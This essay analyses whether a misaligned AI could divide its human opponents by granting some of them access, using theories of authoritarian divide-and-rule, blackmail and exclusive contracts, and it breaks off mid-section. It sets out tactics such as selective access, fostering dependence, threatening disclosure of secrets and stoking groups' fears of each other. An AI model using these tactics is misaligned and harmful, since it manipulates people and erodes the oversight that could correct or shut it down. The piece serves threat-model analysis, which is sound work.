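# Could a misaligned AI divide its human opponents by granting some of them access, without using force?

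## The question and the theory it comes from

Rulers who face several groups of opponents have often kept power by favouring some and shutting out the rest. An AI system whose aims conflict with those of the people around it might be able to do the same, even if it commands no police or soldiers. Suppose three groups want to restrict such a system: a trade union, an association of hospitals, and a small institute that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. The system, or people working on its behalf, offers the hospitals cheap diagnostic work and early access to useful data. It offers the union and the institute nothing, but nobody threatens them with violence. Will the hospitals now keep their worries to themselves, and will they refuse if the other two ask them to join a campaign?

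### Misalignment, access and force

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would oppose. This definition does not assume that the system is conscious or has inner wishes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models relations between humans and AI as a bargain. The model requires only that AI systems act as if they had goals and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended, both of which researchers have already observed.

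*Selective access* means partnership, information or resources that the AI gives to some opposing groups and withholds from others. In the example, the AI gives access to the hospitals but not to the union.

*Without force* means that the AI has no police, army or courts of its own, so it cannot arrest a critic or ban an organisation. It can withdraw a benefit that a group already has, which counts here as acting without force, however much the loss hurts. Blackmail is a borderline case. An AI that threatens to publish a hospital director's private messages uses no violence, but it does more than withdraw a benefit, because the director could end up worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

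Bargaining theory offers a rough way to draw this line. Mohseni separates the *no-interaction baseline*, which is what a party would have if the other did not exist, from the *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if the two fail to agree. A group's disagreement point is somewhere near its baseline if it would lose only what the AI gave it, and below its baseline if the AI can punish it. The test is imperfect because, as Mohseni points out, an AI could also push people below their baseline by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, which is not force in any ordinary sense.

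### Licensed and excluded opponents

The idea that a ruler can quieten opponents by treating them unequally is old. The political scientist Ellen Lust-Okar developed a modern version of it in a 2004 article, *Divided They Rule*, and then in a book, *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World*. In the book's chapter *The Manipulation of Political Opposition*, she quotes a 1588 complaint that Catherine de Medici set the French against one another so that she could rule in the meantime, and cites Aristotle's remark that a tyrant may survive by keeping his subjects busy fighting each other. Lust-Okar studies when this strategy works. Opponents usually compete with one another as well as with the state, and a ruler can interfere in both relationships.

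Most earlier writing on the subject dealt with repression and co-optation. *Repression* is punishment by force, or by legal process backed by force, such as arrest, a ban or violence. *Co-optation* is winning an opponent's restraint with benefits such as office, money or policy concessions. Lust-Okar (2005) looks instead at the rules that decide who may take part in politics. The book's *Conclusion* lists the activities at stake, which are forming parties, opening offices, publishing newspapers and calling conferences. A ruler who allows one group to do these things and forbids another changes how the two groups relate to each other, which a bribe to one politician need not do. In *Structures of Contestation*, the chapter that sets out the framework, Lust-Okar treats such rules as a separate tool alongside repression and co-optation.

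Ghosn's (2009) review of Ellen Lust-Okar's *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World* lists the book's three pure types. In the first two, the ruler either admits every opponent to formal politics, under controls, or excludes them all. Lust-Okar calls both *unified* because all opponents have the same standing. In the third, a *divided structure of contestation*, the ruler admits some opponents and excludes others. The *licensed opposition*, or legal tier, is those allowed to take part in politics on condition that they do not destabilise the regime. The *excluded opposition* is those kept out.

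*Division Leads to Protests* (Ueno, 2024) restates the reasoning that a government licenses moderates because their demands are modest and they are readier to accept rules that the government has tilted against them. Licensed groups can then protest within limits, maintain ties with officials and enjoy some material benefits. But the public trusts them less because they are close to the government, so they lose much of their ability to bring people onto the streets. Excluded groups attract discontented people, but the authorities make it hard for them to gather a crowd.

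In *Opposition Dynamics in Divided SoCs* (SoC is her abbreviation for structure of contestation), Lust-Okar describes licensed groups as committing themselves, in return for their licence, to the stability of the regime. If they break that promise by mobilising "unruly" demonstrations, the ruler punishes them severely. A licensed group therefore risks harsher punishment if it protests alongside excluded groups than if it protests alone, while an excluded group faces lighter sanctions when it marches with legal partners. The whole theory depends on this difference, which makes excluded groups want an alliance that licensed groups have good reason to refuse.

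A few symbols, which are not Lust-Okar's own, make the condition exact. Let $V$ be the value of reform to a licensed group, $p_A$ and $p_J$ the chances of winning it by protesting alone and jointly, and $c_A$ and $c_J$ what each kind of protest costs. The group prefers joint protest to protest alone when

$$(p_J - p_A)V > c_J - c_A.$$

Suppose reform is worth 100 and allies raise the odds of winning it from 10% to 30%. Allies then add 20 to the expected value of protest, so a ruler who wants to keep the groups apart must make the penalty for joint protest exceed the penalty for protesting alone by more than 20. Under a unified structure, joint protest carries no such extra penalty, for reasons Lust-Okar explains in *Dynamics of Opposition in Unified SoCs*. If the ruler has excluded every group, none has much to lose, and if the ruler has admitted every group, protesting together crosses no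 agreed boundary. Joint protest is then more likely to succeed and may even carry a smaller penalty, so moderates should prefer it.

### What happens in a long crisis

The theory's distinctive prediction is about how opponents behave during prolonged economic crises. Under a unified structure, Lust-Okar expects what common sense suggests, that opponents grow bolder as the government weakens. Groups with quite different interests join together, and moderates who have begun demanding reform continue until they get it.

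Under a divided structure, she expects the licensed groups to protest early and then fall silent. They are organised and the government tolerates them, so they can easily mount a protest when the crisis begins. Ghosn adds, from the book, that an early protest also lets them relieve popular pressure before it builds into something outsiders might exploit. But as the crisis drags on, the excluded groups gain strength. Their leaders may still be unwilling to start a protest, but they become more willing to join one that others have started. Any march the licensed groups call may then become a joint one, which is punished more heavily, so they can hardly protest alone any more. Many of them therefore stay out of the crisis, and the ruler gains their silence when popular anger is greatest and their protests would count for most.

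Lust-Okar supports this with a formal model and evidence from Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. According to Ghosn's summary, Morocco and Egypt under President Mubarak had divided structures and showed the predicted silence, while Jordan and earlier Egypt had unified structures and did not. Three countries in one region are a small sample, and adding more countries of the same kind would not solve a further problem for the AI question. All these rulers had police, so we cannot tell from these cases what licences would have achieved alone.

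The excluded groups are also useful to the ruler. In *Formal SoCs and Informal Political Manipulation*, Lust-Okar argues that rulers with a unified structure build up moderates of rival ideologies and co-opt the radicals. Rulers with a divided structure instead try to control the opposition by strengthening the radicals, without co-opting them. The likely reason is that a stronger radical wing gives licensed groups more to fear from any unrest. If so, an AI that copied the method in full would have some use for the critics it excluded, as a way to make the groups with access wary of unrest.

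Ueno tests the theory in Mubarak's Egypt, where it looks strongest. At the end of 2004 a movement called Kifaya ("enough") brought secular and Islamist opponents together in open protest against the president's long tenure. A divided structure is supposed to prevent such cooperation, and Egypt's had hardly changed since the 1990s. Ueno argues that dividing the opposition into tiers also splits each group from within. Leaders of the licensed parties kept the benefits for themselves and people close to them, and in 1996 a quarrel over who should edit a party newspaper drove out two prominent members. In the Muslim Brotherhood, the main excluded group, a faction left after trying to win legal status without the leadership's permission. Both sets of dissidents founded new parties, which the government refused to license. Neither party had a licence to protect or enough followers to dominate the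 other, so they cooperated.

This study covers only one country, and other scholars give more weight to the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, the Iraq War and a loosening of government control. Ueno also accepts that the established parties and the Brotherhood were not central to the rise of these protests, much as Lust-Okar would expect. Lust-Okar's prediction held for the organisations but not for some of the people who had left them. Similarly, if an AI won over the leaders of a critical organisation by granting them access, members who got nothing from the deal might leave, and they would have no access to lose.

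### From governments to AI systems

An AI without force would have much less to work with than the rulers Lust-Okar describes. In her account, rulers use repression for several purposes, including punishing licensed groups that break their promise and holding down excluded groups. Gifts may not be able to serve all of these purposes. In the inequality above, the AI would have to create the whole gap between $c_J$ and $c_A$ with benefits it can take back.

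No published study appears to have tested whether an AI could do this. Some recent work comes near.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people in a game where three players divided 12 points. Any two could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. In groups that contained both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled Human. They were included in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for players labelled Human, but most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares when they were included. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little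 difference, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

So people may start out reluctant to bargain with an AI, which would then have to offer a critic more to win them over. The experiment doesn't show more than that, because the "AI" had nothing to give that the other players lacked and was itself the one at risk of exclusion. A misaligned AI with valuable data or computing power to hand out would be in a very different position.

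*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a game-theoretic model of a movement split between people whose livelihoods AI already threatens and people it will threaten later. When the other side is strong enough, the movement's chance of winning is highest if it is fully united, and shrinks towards zero as it breaks into more parts. AI companies and others with a stake in AI's spread divide the movement by playing down AI's future dangers so that later victims wait and see, and no AI system in the model chooses whom to favour.

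Mohseni does give the AI interests of its own, and asks which humans keep any leverage over it. Suppose the AI depends on some input, such as labour or chips. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. A coalition that jointly controls the supply avoids this. In a computed example, a small group with such control stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, even though the AI cares about no one. The rest of the population needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay better off. A favoured tier can thus arise from ordinary trade without anyone intending it. The model also implies that a misaligned AI would gain from keeping suppliers from combining, but Mohseni does not model how it might do so. The groups in the model also choose only the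 terms on which they sell, so it does not cover decisions about whether to protest.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Theory comes first because it can separate the effects of repression that the loss of a benefit might also produce from those it could not. Formal models can then show when an offer, or mere doubt about one's allies, is enough to break up a group. Laboratory experiments test such offers on real people, but with small sums of money. Governments have used rewards to divide domestic opponents and hostile alliances, and companies have worked closely with some of their critics while keeping others at a distance. The stakes in these cases are real, but the effect of the reward is hard to isolate. Many scenarios of AI takeover draw analogies from historical conquests. Tests of AI systems and records of their use provide evidence on whether such systems would try to divide people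 this way. Surveys provide evidence about the people who would receive the offers, including how much they already disagree.

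## What repression does in the bargain, and what losing access could replace

A ruler who licenses some opponents and excludes others uses force for four purposes. The ruler punishes licensed groups that join the excluded ones, and keeps excluded groups out of legal politics. Arrests make it dangerous for an excluded group to protest alone. Finally, a visible police force persuades everyone that the ruler will still be in power next year. If licensed groups doubted that, they would have little reason to protect their licences.

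An AI without police could instead withdraw access, make groups more dependent on access so that losing it hurts more, or threaten to disclose their secrets. These substitutes might do the first job of repression fairly well. They do the second and third badly, and how well they do the fourth depends mostly on whether people can still switch the AI off.

### An invented example

In the earlier example, hospitals receive cheap diagnostic work from an AI, while a trade union and a safety institute receive nothing. Suppose a joint protest by all three has a 40% chance of winning new rules that the hospitals value at 100. The hospitals' expected gain is then 40. These figures and those that follow are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

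To see what force contributes, imagine first that the AI does have police. Let $p$ be the chance that joint protest succeeds and $V$ the value of the prize. Let $c$ be the cost of protesting, $r$ the expected repression, $a$ the access that the group would lose, and $f$ the expected harm if an excluded rival takes over. The group stays quiet when

$$c + r + a + f > pV.$$

This condition compares joint protest with silence, because late in a crisis a licensed group can hardly protest alone.

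If the burden of protesting is 5, expected repression is 30, lost access is 10 and the risk from the rival is 10, the total is 55. That exceeds the expected gain of 40, so the hospitals stay quiet. Without the police, the total falls to 25 and the hospitals join. To keep them out without the police, the AI would have to put access worth more than 25 at stake, which is more than two and a half times the original 10.

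The AI does not have to replace all 30 points of repression, because the ruler with police had 15 points more than it needed. If the ruler had barely kept the hospitals quiet, the AI would have to replace much more.

Adding the harms together also hides differences in who bears them. Arrests harm the leaders who decided to march, whereas losing cheap diagnostic work harms budgets and patients. A director might accept that loss on principle. An AI could narrow this difference by rewarding directors personally, but that would risk walkouts like those from Egypt's licensed parties.

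### Making access costlier to lose

Withdrawing access alone can take from a group only what the access was worth, and if another supplier offers a similar service, the group loses only the difference between the two. It also works only once. After the AI has cut the hospitals off, it has nothing more to take from them and they have no reason left to hold back from opposing it, whereas a government can arrest the same people again. The AI may also lose something itself if the hospitals were supplying it with data, income or respectability.

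The nearest example of a government using withdrawal as its main penalty is Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which ruled for most of the twentieth century. *Tragic Brilliance* (Diaz-Cayeros, Magaloni and Weingast, 2003) models the PRI's threat to punish localities that elected the opposition, and its evidence from municipalities supports the model. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, most people in a town might prefer the opposition's candidate for local office, but they had to remember that the PRI controlled the national government and the money it sent to the town. Many such towns could therefore support a party they disliked without the police forcing them to.

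But the PRI could also tax. A town that voted for the opposition still paid into the national budget and risked getting less back, which left it worse off than if it had had no dealings with the central government. An AI that merely stops giving something away can't penalise people in this way.

In Venezuela, the government penalized individuals. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, recounts how President Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office in 2004 and circulated their names through the bureaucracy with a program called Maisanta. According to research that Xu cites, the earnings of those identified as opponents then dropped by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. These average losses are modest for a government that controlled so many jobs and contracts, though averages can hide ruin for a few people. Xu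 treats the episode as a form of repression.

Dependence could raise the ceiling on what the AI's opponents lose when it withdraws access. Suppose the hospitals dismiss their radiologists because the AI reads scans more cheaply, and then let it organise their records. Access was worth 10 to them when they accepted it, but they might now lose 30 if it were suddenly cut off, because patients would go without diagnoses while the hospitals hired and retrained staff. Their total loss from joining the protest rises to 45, so they stay quiet. In bargaining theory terms, their disagreement point has fallen below their no-interaction baseline, although the AI has only offered a service and threatened to end it. It may not even need to make the threat, since a hospital board can work out what it would lose in a quarrel.

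This takes time, and the hospitals can anticipate it. They could keep some radiologists, pay a second supplier or insist on a long notice period, each of which lowers $a$. A board that expects to become dependent might also demand much better terms before agreeing. Dependence is therefore most likely where these precautions are expensive or where competitors who skip them gain an advantage.

### Threatening to disclose secrets

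Disclosure can leave a group worse off than it was before it met the AI, and it can also harm groups that never had access. *Kompromat* (Choy, 2020), named after the Russian word for compromising material, models a state that tolerates widespread crime, collects evidence of it and then blackmails the criminals. The threat works because citizens want to punish criminals even when they lose something by doing so. Choy finds that such regimes arise where the state has little capacity to raise revenue and either very low or very high police capacity. This kind of blackmail therefore does not always require strong police, which makes the comparison with an AI less far-fetched.

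Yet a state that blackmails people usually controls what happens after disclosure. *Peculiar strength of a «weak state»* (Riabchuk, 2018) describes a "blackmail state" in post-Soviet Ukraine that rested on corruption, compromising files and the selective application of the law. Officials there could prosecute one offender and spare another, so in effect they were offering impunity. An AI could offer only its own silence, because it cannot stop a journalist from finding the same documents or a prosecutor from acting on them. It also cannot make a court consider material that it releases.

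In *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, Nalepa and Sonin (2023) model a blackmailer who is separate from the government, alongside an incumbent, an opposition leader and voters who know that the opposition leader may have something to hide. They ask why politicians so seldom adopt rules that would open the files and end the blackmail, such as lustration, the screening of public figures for past collaboration with a secret police. They explain why even politicians with clean records may avoid lustration, although it would let them prove to voters that their records are clean. Openness would also be a defence against an AI, but the model gives a reason to doubt that organisations would adopt it unprompted.

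Blackmail would also interfere with the AI's other methods. Hubert and Little study organisations that use kompromat to control their own subordinates, and identify two drawbacks. The material may leak by accident, and even without a leak, common knowledge that an organisation uses it may lead a subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth to stop communicating. Hospitals that learned of one threat would likewise stop confiding in the system, which would then lose both their secrets and their dependence on it. A director who received a threat could also take it to the AI's developers, who would then have unusually clear evidence of misalignment.

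### Critics who have no access to lose

A government that refuses to license a party can also close its offices and stop its newspaper, whereas an AI that refuses to work with the safety institute leaves it free to publish, raise money and call meetings. Because all three groups remain legal, the situation is closer to what Lust-Okar calls a unified structure, except that one group receives a subsidy. She expects opponents in a unified structure to join forces.

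The gap would narrow if access became essential to politics itself. Campaigners might come to need AI systems to reach supporters and analyse evidence, and a system that served only some of them would handicap the rest. This would resemble a ban only if the refused groups had no other supplier. The AI could also require the hospitals, as a condition of access, not to share a platform with the institute. The hospitals would then do some of the excluding for the AI, though only within their own circle.

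Lone protest is even harder to discourage. Without arrests, excluded groups escape most of what makes mobilising harder for them, and they can still exploit popular anger, an advantage Ghosn mentions. The AI cannot deter the institute by threatening to withdraw access, because the institute receives nothing, or by threatening disclosure if the institute has nothing to hide. The AI could offer it money, but then the institute would no longer be excluded.

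The hospitals' silence also helps an AI less than it would help a dictator. A dictator who keeps the licensed parties from protesting may face no protest at all, because the other parties are afraid to start one. If the union can strike whenever it likes, the hospitals' silence only makes the movement smaller. But the lack of repression could also help the AI, because a union that risks no sanctions doesn't need legal partners to shield it from them and might try less hard to win over the hospitals.

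### Staying in place

Access is valuable only while the AI can provide it. Suppose the hospitals believe there is a 50% chance that the AI's developers or a court will soon shut it down, whatever the hospitals do. They will value any promised benefit half as much. In the example, the AI would have to promise more than 50 to put more than 25 at stake. The same doubt weakens a threat of later punishment.

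Police help a ruler partly by defeating attempts to remove him and partly by hiding how many people would support one. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* that severe repression can leave both the dictator and the opposition unsure how popular the dictator is. An AI in a country with honest polls and a free press could not rely on this uncertainty, because its critics could find out how many other people agreed with them.

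Dependence also helps the AI by making access more valuable. If banks, ministries and hospitals all rely on the system, it becomes harder to shut down, so people expect it to last and every group values its access more. But if a few large users leave, the system becomes easier to shut down, people become less confident that it will last, and the remaining users have less reason to protect their access.

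### Fear of the excluded rival

The 10 points for the risk of a rival taking over involve no repression by the AI. A group may dislike the present arrangement and still prefer it to what an uprising might bring. *Missing the Third Wave* (Ellen Lust, formerly Lust-Okar, 2011) uses this fear to explain why Middle Eastern and North African governments resisted democracy for decades while many others democratized. Secular opponents of these governments often wanted free elections, but suspected that Islamist movements would win them and then abolish them. Rulers encouraged this suspicion and presented themselves as the familiar, lesser evil.

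The region's recent history made the warning believable. In Iran, the Islamist government that replaced the Shah repressed secularists who had helped to overthrow him. In Algeria, the army staged a coup in 1992 to stop elections that an Islamist party, the Islamic Salvation Front, was winning. Many secularists supported the coup. One explained that, given a choice between an Islamist leader and a general, "I chose the general".

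Excluding Islamists made secularists fear them more. Nobody could judge the strength of an illegal movement from its membership lists or the size of its rallies. Repression strengthened the movement's radical wing at the expense of its moderates, and militants used violence to look more powerful than they were. Secularists who rarely dealt with Islamists could not tell which speeches expressed real intentions and which were only meant to rouse supporters. Where Islamists had worked in the open, as the Muslim Brotherhood had in Jordan, secularists feared them less and joined them in pressing for reform.

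Lust tests this on 42 countries with Muslim majorities, although missing data reduce the main regressions to between 26 and 28. They mainly compare changes in democracy scores after 1980 between countries whose governments allowed independent Islamist organisations to take part in politics that year and countries whose governments did not. On a standard scale from −10 to +10, countries in the region that allowed them gained about 8 points more by 1990 than those that did not, other things being equal. Elsewhere, countries that allowed them gained about 6 points less. By 2000 neither difference was clear. Nine explanatory variables are a lot for 27 countries. The regressions also measure only reform, so the evidence that fear was the reason comes from the interviews and case histories. Lust interprets the regional difference as showing that exclusion did the most harm where people remembered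 alliances that had ended badly.

The hospitals might similarly fear that the union would use a successful campaign to gain control over staffing, or that the institute would push for a ban that covered software the hospitals valued. Without inventing anything, an AI that advised all of them could draw attention to the most alarming things each had said about the others, much as rulers in the region kept bringing up Iran and Algeria.

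Fear of the alternative protects a ruler only if the ruler is the lesser evil, a point Lust takes from the political scientist Michael Herb. Saudi Arabia's government already imposed strict rules on dress and behaviour, so secularists there had less to lose from an Islamist successor. Similarly, an AI that was already reducing the hospitals' control over staffing could not frighten the hospitals with the union's ambitions.

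### Why removing repression cuts both ways

So far the example has removed repression and left everything else unchanged. But excluded groups that no longer fear arrest can recruit openly and bring larger crowds. This makes joint protest more likely to succeed, and it may also make moderates more afraid of what success would bring.

The two effects are easier to compare if the rival can take over only after a successful protest. If a protest has a 40% chance of winning, an expected harm of 10 then means a harm of 25 if it wins. Suppose freedom for the excluded groups raises the chance of winning to 60%. The table keeps the cost of protest at 5 and the value of access at 10, and varies how much the rival would harm the hospitals after a victory.

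| Excluded groups, without repression | Chance of winning | Harm from rival after a win | Expected gain | Total cost | Hospitals' choice | Access needed to keep them quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than before | 40% | 25 | 40 | 25 | Join | More than 25 |
| Stronger, feared as before | 60% | 25 | 60 | 30 | Join | More than 40 |
| Stronger, feared less | 60% | 10 | 60 | 21 | Join | More than 49 |
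| Stronger, feared much more | 60% | 80 | 60 | 63 | Stay quiet | More than 7 |

A higher chance of winning raises the expected gain and the expected harm in the same proportion, so by itself it makes protest more attractive. Fear keeps the hospitals from protesting only if they also become much more afraid of what would follow a victory. At a 60% chance of winning and with access worth 10, the harm would have to exceed 75, three times its original level.

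Whether freedom makes a rival more or less frightening may depend on how suddenly it arrives. Algeria legalised its Islamists after long exclusion, and they won local elections in 1990. Many of their voters only opposed the system, but nobody could separate those votes from support for Islamist aims, and secularists became afraid. In Egypt, contact between secularists and the Muslim Brotherhood grew more slowly, and both boycotted the second round of the 2010 parliamentary elections together. Lust traces the 2011 uprising partly to their cooperation. But discontent had also grown by then, and Lust accepts that enough of it can overcome even a strong fear of the rival.

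Ending repression may also change how groups feel about each other. *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization* (Nugent, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment that prompted participants to think about repression that was either targeted at one group or widespread. The prompt about targeted repression increased people's attachment to their own group and the distance between groups, while the prompt about widespread repression reduced both. An earlier version, *The Psychology of Repression and Polarization in Authoritarian Regimes* (Nugent, 2018), also reports that the prompt about widespread repression made people identify more with the other group. A ruler who arrests only some opponents may therefore divide the opposition without calculating what anyone stands to lose. Giving gifts to only some groups might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test this.

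Hospitals, unions and research institutes in a democracy have usually dealt with one another for years, so they are more like the Jordanian opposition than the Algerian one. This suggests that an AI that never had police would face critics who were fairly strong and not especially afraid of each other. It would then have to rely more on access and make the larger concessions shown in the middle rows of the table.

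### Whether rulers replace force with benefits

If benefits can replace force, rulers who hand out more of them should need less repression, but if benefits work only when backed by force, rulers should tend to use the two together. Political scientists have found some evidence of both patterns, partly because "repression" and "co-optation" each cover several different things.

In *A Dictator's Toolkit*, a statistical study, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor (2014) find that dictators who co-opt opponents through parties and legislatures censor less but torture and imprison more. They argue that seats and party posts bring opponents out of the general public and into positions where the ruler can identify and watch them, which reduces the need for broad restrictions that anger everyone. But a rival can use an official position to build a following, so the dictator uses violence against individuals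 to counter that danger.

A hospital that accepts a partnership with an AI reveals much about its plans and weak points, which helps the AI. But the hospital also gains data and standing that it could later use against the AI. Dictators have dealt with this kind of problem by jailing people.

The result may not hold for every institution. Rivera (2017), in *Authoritarian Institutions and State Repression*, studies non-democracies between 1976 and 2007 and finds that elected legislatures reduce repression while opposition parties increase it. Organised opponents seem to provoke the repression, and a selective AI would be giving resources to exactly these groups.

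Several writers regard repression and co-optation as complementary. Gerschewski (2023), in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, bases a theory of autocracy on the idea that repression, co-optation and legitimation complement one another. *Repression, Co-optation, and Legitimation* (2025), a review of the literature on Egypt under President Sisi, describes how the government reinforces mass arrests with selective co-optation, which divides opposition groups. Ash (2017), in *The Election Trap*, a study of Belarus, notes that, according to prominent work, fragmenting an opposition requires both side-payments and repression.

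There is also evidence that co-optation can substitute for violence. Mohamed (2025), in *From Cooptation to Violence*, argues that regimes holding contested elections turn to violence where they have poor prospects of co-opting local elites, competitors and voters, and where violence does them little political damage. But even where co-optation succeeds, the people who accept the benefits know that the government has police in reserve, and no study of this kind can observe a ruler without police.

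Xu provides the most detailed evidence of a trade-off. Xu argues that a dictator who cannot tell radicals from moderates spends money on benefits for everyone, such as welfare, because these satisfy the moderates and leave the radicals without allies. With surveillance, the dictator can identify and arrest the radicals, and so spend less on welfare. Xu tests this with China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system introduced in different counties at different times. Across about 2,860 counties, Xu compares changes in those that had completed a phase of the system with changes over the same years in those that had not.

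The first phase linked population databases to identity checks and internet monitoring. After 2005, counties with a completed system spent an estimated 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they would have without it. Two alternative methods gave estimates of 6.9% and 3.6%. The second phase added street cameras, and pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13 per county. Welfare spending grew more slowly in counties with surveillance. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the rise in security spending, so that rise cannot explain the whole shortfall. Both measures of repression have flaws, since security budgets also pay for ordinary crime-fighting and the list of prisoners is incomplete, but both increased with surveillance.

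The benefits in this trade-off went to everyone, unlike selective access. Xu thinks stable dictatorships without large oil or mineral revenues seldom rely on selective benefits, for several reasons. The cost rises with each person the ruler pays, and radicals demand so much that imprisoning them is cheaper. Unequal treatment breeds resentment, which can itself start protests. Either side may also break the bargain once it has what it wants.

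An AI would escape some of these difficulties. It could serve one more hospital at little extra cost, and it might know enough about each group to make offers that fit. Xu cannot rule out that Chinese officials also used surveillance to aim benefits at particular people. But a safety institute could hardly accept payment for its silence without abandoning its purpose, and the AI could not use prison as a cheaper alternative. Low costs could also increase the resentment. A government can tell excluded groups that it has run short of money, but if an AI could serve the union almost for free, the union's members will know it refused them on purpose.

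## Models of division by offers and by doubt

So far the hospitals have treated the chance that a protest succeeds as a fixed number. In practice it depends on what the union and the institute do, and they are both trying to guess what the hospitals will do. An AI could exploit this by persuading one group to stay out, which would give the others less reason to carry on even though the AI had given them nothing.

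*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) suggests that the maxim covers several related ideas with different mechanisms. Selective access could work through at least two mechanisms. The AI might offer one group access in return for abandoning a campaign that needs its support. Or it might leave a group unsure whether an attack on someone else concerns it.

### Paying one buyer and not the other

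Economists have studied such payments most closely in *exclusive contracts*, in which a customer promises to buy from only one seller. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued in 1978 that a dominant seller could not profitably use them to shut out competitors. *Exclusive Dealing* (Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Wiley, 2013) explains his reasoning with a shop that gains $450 from a product when competition holds the price at $10, and $112.50 when a monopolist charges $25. The shop would want at least the difference, $337.50, to sign an exclusive contract. But the monopolist would earn only $225 from that shop, so it would lose money on every contract.

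Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, had found an exception, which arises when a new seller needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. If there are 100 customers and a newcomer needs 15, the established seller has to sign up only 86. A customer who expects the others to sign also expects no newcomer to appear, so it loses nothing by signing and needs almost no payment. If customers instead expect one another to refuse, they all refuse, and that outcome can sustain itself too.

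Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in a 2000 comment that the established seller need not rely on such pessimism. It can compensate some buyers in full and cover those payments with what it earns from the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new seller needs both of two buyers to survive. Each buyer would gain 9 from its arrival, and the established seller will earn 6 from each buyer if the new seller stays away. Paying both buyers 9 to sign would cost the established seller 18 and earn it 12, a loss of 6.

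Now suppose the seller pays the first buyer 9 and offers the second nothing. The first buyer signs, because the payment makes up for everything it gives up (an extra penny would make signing strictly better than refusing). The newcomer can no longer win both buyers, so it stays away, and the second buyer has to pay the monopoly price even though it signed nothing. The seller spends 9 and earns 12, for a profit of 3. The first buyer is no worse off than it would have been with competition, while the second loses 9.

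Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2015), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, restate the general condition. Let $N$ be the number of buyers and $K$ the number who must sign to keep the newcomer out. Let $x$ be what each buyer would gain from competition and $\pi$ what the seller earns from each buyer without it. Paying $K$ buyers in full and the rest nothing is worthwhile when

$$N\pi \ge Kx.$$

The hospitals, the union and the institute can take the place of the buyers, and a successful campaign for new rules can take the place of the newcomer. A coalition is cheapest to break when it needs every member. Suppose the rules are worth 9 to each group, and the AI gains 6 from each group, or 18 in total, if the rules never come. If the campaign needs all three groups, the AI can pay one of them 9 and come out 9 ahead. If any two groups are enough, it has to pay two of them a total of 18, which cancels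 its gain. If any one group could win alone, the AI would have to pay all three a total of 27 and would lose 9.

These calculations assume that the groups cannot bargain with one another. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000), in *Naked Exclusion*, their reply to Segal and Whinston, say the result requires that the victims expect the tactic to work and be unable to coordinate against it. In the example with two buyers, the second would pay up to 9 to stop the first from signing. The first could then gain as much as 18 by refusing, while the seller could offer at most the 12 it would earn. A union could in principle outbid the AI in the same way, though unions seldom have money to give to hospitals, and the hospitals would also have to keep their side of the bargain.

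Secrecy makes division by payment harder, which matters because an AI system normally deals with each user separately. If the second buyer believed that the first had already accepted 9, it would sign for 1, because it would expect the newcomer to stay away whether or not it signed. But the seller needs only one signature, so it could secretly offer the second buyer 1 and the first buyer nothing, and make 11 instead of 3. Buyers who understand this will not believe that the seller is really paying one of them 9. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer prove that when offers are secret, division by payment fails under both of the assumptions economists usually make about what buyers believe. Exclusion through pure pessimism still works, since it costs the seller nothing. Binding public announcements could also make division by payment work, but a misaligned AI could hardly announce that it was paying hospitals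 for their silence. *Naked Exclusion*, a laboratory study by Landeo and Spier, also found that secret offers weakened the seller.

The model also depends on courts, because the seller must be able to sue a buyer who takes the money and then deals with the newcomer. Even enforceable contracts may not be enough. Simpson and Wickelgren (2007), in *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition*, show that the result no longer holds when the buyers are final consumers who can break the contract and compensate the seller for its lost profit. On the figures above, a buyer would break the contract because it would gain 9 from competition and owe 6 in damages. Exclusion can still work when the buyers compete with one another, perhaps because competition would force them to pass most of the savings on to their own customers. Hospitals that compete for patients may therefore be easier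 to sign up than a union.

Ramseyer and colleagues report that American judges now approve most exclusive contracts but still ban some, so sellers cannot always rely on the courts. An AI that traded access for silence would be in a weaker position than any ordinary seller, because it could not sue a hospital that accepted the access and then joined the campaign. If the company that runs the AI sued on its behalf, the bargain would become public. The AI would have to enforce the bargain by withdrawing access.

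It is unclear how often sellers exclude rivals this way. In their reply, Rasmusen and colleagues say that the facts of the three leading US Supreme Court cases do not fit the theory, which had not yet been tested in other ways. Ramseyer and colleagues later criticised an appeal court for banning the exclusive contracts of Dentsply, which sold three quarters of the false teeth in America. They thought too many retailers remained free for the contracts to have shut out competitors. By the same reasoning, an AI that won over most of its critics could still fail if enough critics remained to run a campaign.

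### Doubt about who is next

In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) leave payments out of their basic model and ask how far doubt alone can divide two victims. An attacker wants control over two possible victims, or concessions from them. Everyone knows which victim the attacker values more, but only the attacker knows how much each is worth to it. A victim might lose territory, political autonomy or access to a market, so the attacker does not need an army.

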